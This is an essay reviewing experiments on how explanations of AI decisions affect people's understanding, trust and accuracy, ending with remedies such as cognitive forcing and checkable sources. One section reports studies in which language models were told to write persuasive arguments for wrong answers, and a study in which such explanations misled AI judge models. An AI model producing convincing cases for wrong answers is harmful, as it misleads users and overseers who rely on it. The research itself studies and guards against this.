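People who do read an explanation may think they understand more than they do. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated it in 2002. Participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, then explained step by step how four of them worked. Afterwards, they lowered their ratings. Participants overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

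One likely cause is that people who can name a system's parts assume they know how the parts work together. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses another likely cause, which is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. A highly self-descriptive AI system could encourage this confusion because it is so easy to learn to use.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people who read SHAP explanations. They showed 40 participants, and then another 107 online, a table of 16 loan requests with a model's predictions of default and shading to show how much each fact contributed. Participants felt they understood the model less well after the researchers tested their understanding. The researchers point out that Shapley values hide interactions between inputs. Someone who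 studied several explanations of the lender's formula from the earlier sections could name all three inputs and still not realise that a clean payment record counts only if income is sufficient.

### Explanations without content

An explanation can affect people even if it tells them nothing. "We refused your application because our system's assessment was negative" has the form of a reason but only repeats the decision. Researchers call such explanations "placebic". *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews several experiments with them. In one, which tested a system that recommended healthy choices, a placebic explanation changed people's trust as much as a real one did. In another, people were much more likely to agree with an AI classifier when they saw a placebic explanation than when they saw none. But two other studies found effects only when people thought a human had written the explanation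 or made the decision.

Real explanations do not always increase trust. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that they increased trust among 213 participants, whether they took the form of pictures, rules or sentences. But in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations lowered reported trust in the most accurate classifier. With a mediocre classifier, low-fidelity explanations reduced trust, while high-fidelity ones made no significant difference. People can evidently reject an explanation that looks like nonsense. Language models rarely write such obvious nonsense, and *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) observes that the more a text resembles understanding, the harder its mistakes are to identify.

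### Which flaws people notice

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people notice flaws in fluent reasoning. Each of the 800 participants saw a picture, a short description of a situation, and an AI system's reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with the verdict and how far they trusted the system.

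| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Most people missed the omissions. Omissions were also the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in unaltered reasoning from six models. This is a particular problem for refusal letters, which can mislead applicants by leaving things out. Confident wording such as "it is evident that" also made people less likely to notice flaws, although it didn't change their level of agreement or trust.

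Participants who agreed with the verdict reported fewer errors. Park and colleagues suggest that agreement makes people less critical, but people may also agree less because they found an error. The detection rates may be higher than in everyday use, where nobody asks readers whether the reasoning contains an error.

### Decisions with and without explanations

Explanations can make decisions more accurate merely by persuading people to follow an accurate system. Bansal and colleagues reviewed earlier studies that reported benefits and found that in each one, the AI would have done better without the human. In one study, people identified deceptive reviews with 51.1% accuracy on their own and 74.6% with help, while the AI alone achieved 87.0%.

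Bansal and colleagues tested 1,626 people on tasks chosen because people and the AI were about equally good at them. Participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, or answered logic questions from an American law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. Highlighting the words behind the answer gave 88%, which was not significantly different. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects offset each other.

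In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) showed 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Some clinicians also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray the AI had relied on.

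| AI predictions | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to clinicians' 73.0% accuracy without AI. With the biased model, explanations made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. The data don't rule out a benefit of up to about seven points, but clinicians who saw the heatmaps still did much worse than those without AI.

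A faithful explanation can fail because its reader doesn't know what it implies. For example, one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith report that its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. This was a real clue to the bias, but a clinician would have had to work out that a highlighted bone meant the model was responding to the patient's age.

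Other medical studies found that explanations added little to the AI's advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap as well. The gain from adding the heatmap was not significant. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors prescribed doses of two drugs. The AI's suggestions strongly influenced them, but adding an explanation did not increase the influence. The doctors' reports of how useful they found the explanations were unrelated to whether the explanations had affected their prescriptions, so users' satisfaction is poor evidence that explanations work.

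### Arguments for wrong answers

Language models can write a persuasive case for almost any answer. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) told several models to argue for the second-best answer to common-sense questions. GPT-4's arguments raised people's ratings of how convincing these answers were from 2.96 to 3.53 out of 5, while two other models' arguments raised the ratings by 0.1 or less. GPT-4 mostly stressed the answer's advantages over the alternatives and selected evidence in its favour.

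Ajwani and colleagues instructed the models to convince people that the answer was "definitely correct", so the experiment doesn't show how often models mislead people who ask an ordinary question. Some of the answers counted as wrong were also debatable, such as "trouble" for a question about what the government sometimes has too much of.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, collected 3,000 ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. An argument from GPT-4o in favour of a wrong answer raised its rating by almost half a point. Arguments against right answers changed ratings more, lowering them by 1.39 points on questions about social situations and 1.08 on general ones. For example, one question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o argued that a bedroom was implausible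 because many people share one, a familiar fact that the argument made seem more important.

Arguments for right answers also slightly lowered the ratings of those answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that readers start to doubt something obvious when someone argues for it.

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) used harder questions, giving each of 205 participants 40 tasks from a test of academic and professional knowledge. The AI's answers were right on 10 tasks, with ordinary explanations, and wrong on the other 30, with explanations designed to be persuasive. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave their reason.

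| Responses | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Based on own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |

About 65% of responses gave the explanation as the reason, and in these cases people trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. Fan and colleagues emphasise this result, but the other rows show that people were much harder to mislead when they knew something about the question or could follow the logic themselves. In medicine and business, people trusted wrong answers more than right ones. The most persuasive explanations combined citations or statistics with a neutral tone, while flattery and emotional appeals generally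 did worse.

Persuasive explanations can also mislead AI systems that replace human reviewers. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 AI models judged answers to questions about images. The models could answer the questions themselves with 93.2% accuracy on average. They rejected 84% of wrong answers when no explanation was given, and 77% when the answers came with persuasive explanations.

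### When explanations helped

As an exception to their main result, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people about 5% more accurate on book reviews when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and the researchers suggest that participants noticed them and learned to rely on the AI less. Useful content also matters. *Beyond Satisfaction* reports that people who received actionable explanations of chess puzzles did significantly better on later tests than people who received placebic ones.

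In *LLM4Trust* (2026), a language model's explanations made 20 volunteers 28.97% more accurate on 12 questions about whom or what to trust, and 24.73% more confident. These gains don't show whether the volunteers could spot the model's mistakes. If the model was usually right, they could have improved just by believing it.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) avoided this difficulty in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* by making half the AI's answers wrong. High school graduates judged answers to difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian university entrance exam. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers.

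| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| The full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against really helped people to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and that the other explanations were persuasive but uninformative. Their figures don't support this. People who saw the full chain of thought accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and no more wrong ones, so they distinguished the two about as well as people who saw the arguments for and against. Every type of explanation increased the difference between how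 often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. But each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

The study also shows why an explanation's popularity is a poor guide to its faithfulness. In 83.0% of cases, participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the full chain of thought. But a different model had written the one-sided argument after seeing the answer.

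Arguments on both sides may help only when people don't already know the answer. Palta and colleagues tried them on common-sense questions, which people judge well without help. The average gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers shrank from about 1.8 points to 1.0 on questions about social situations, and from about 1.9 to 1.5 on general questions. People still rated the right answers higher, but weak objections made them less sure of answers that were obviously true.

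### Remedies

Asking people for their own judgement first should make them less likely to accept a convincing argument for a wrong answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that such "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept an AI's advice, can reduce over-reliance. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that this will work best for people who know the subject. A loan officer can form a view of an applicant's finances before seeing the model's prediction, but the high school graduates had little basis for a first judgement on most of the exam problems.

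Stating the AI's uncertainty takes little effort, and in experiments by Bansal and colleagues it worked as well as explanations. Some participants set a confidence threshold, such as 85%, and distrusted any answer below it. But Palod and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores adjusted people's trust without making their decisions more accurate, because people couldn't tell which of several equally confident answers were wrong. The scores also have to be accurate, but language models tend to be overconfident.

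Bansal and colleagues tested a system that explained only its own answer when it was confident, and also explained the alternative when it wasn't. People agreed less often with its uncertain answers, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Doubting the AI's answer doesn't help much if a person can't find a better one. Palod and colleagues mention a similar result by Bo and colleagues, whose interventions reduced over-reliance on language models without making people better at deciding when to rely on them.

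Evidence that people can check is more promising. In a study by Kim and colleagues, also described by Palod and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. But citations and statistics also made the false explanations in the experiment by Fan and colleagues so persuasive. A source protects people only if it is relevant and they open it, so designers should link to the exact passage rather than add a list of references.

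Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that a language model present the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. People could then assess its text as an argument instead of reading it as a report of how the model reached its answer. This approach suits experts better than lay people, since a doctor may spot faulty reasoning behind technical terms that impress a patient. The doctor would still have to notice what the model had left out, and Park and colleagues found that omissions are the kind of flaw people most often miss.

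A bank could combine several of these measures. The loan officer would record her own assessment, then see the model's prediction and a warning if the training data contained few similar applicants. She could also test an explanation by changing a fact in the application and running the model again, instead of judging how convincing the explanation sounds.

The applicant has none of these tools. The experiments on reliance also provide little evidence about whether explanations help people like her contest a decision, because their participants judged an AI's advice rather than challenging a decision about themselves.
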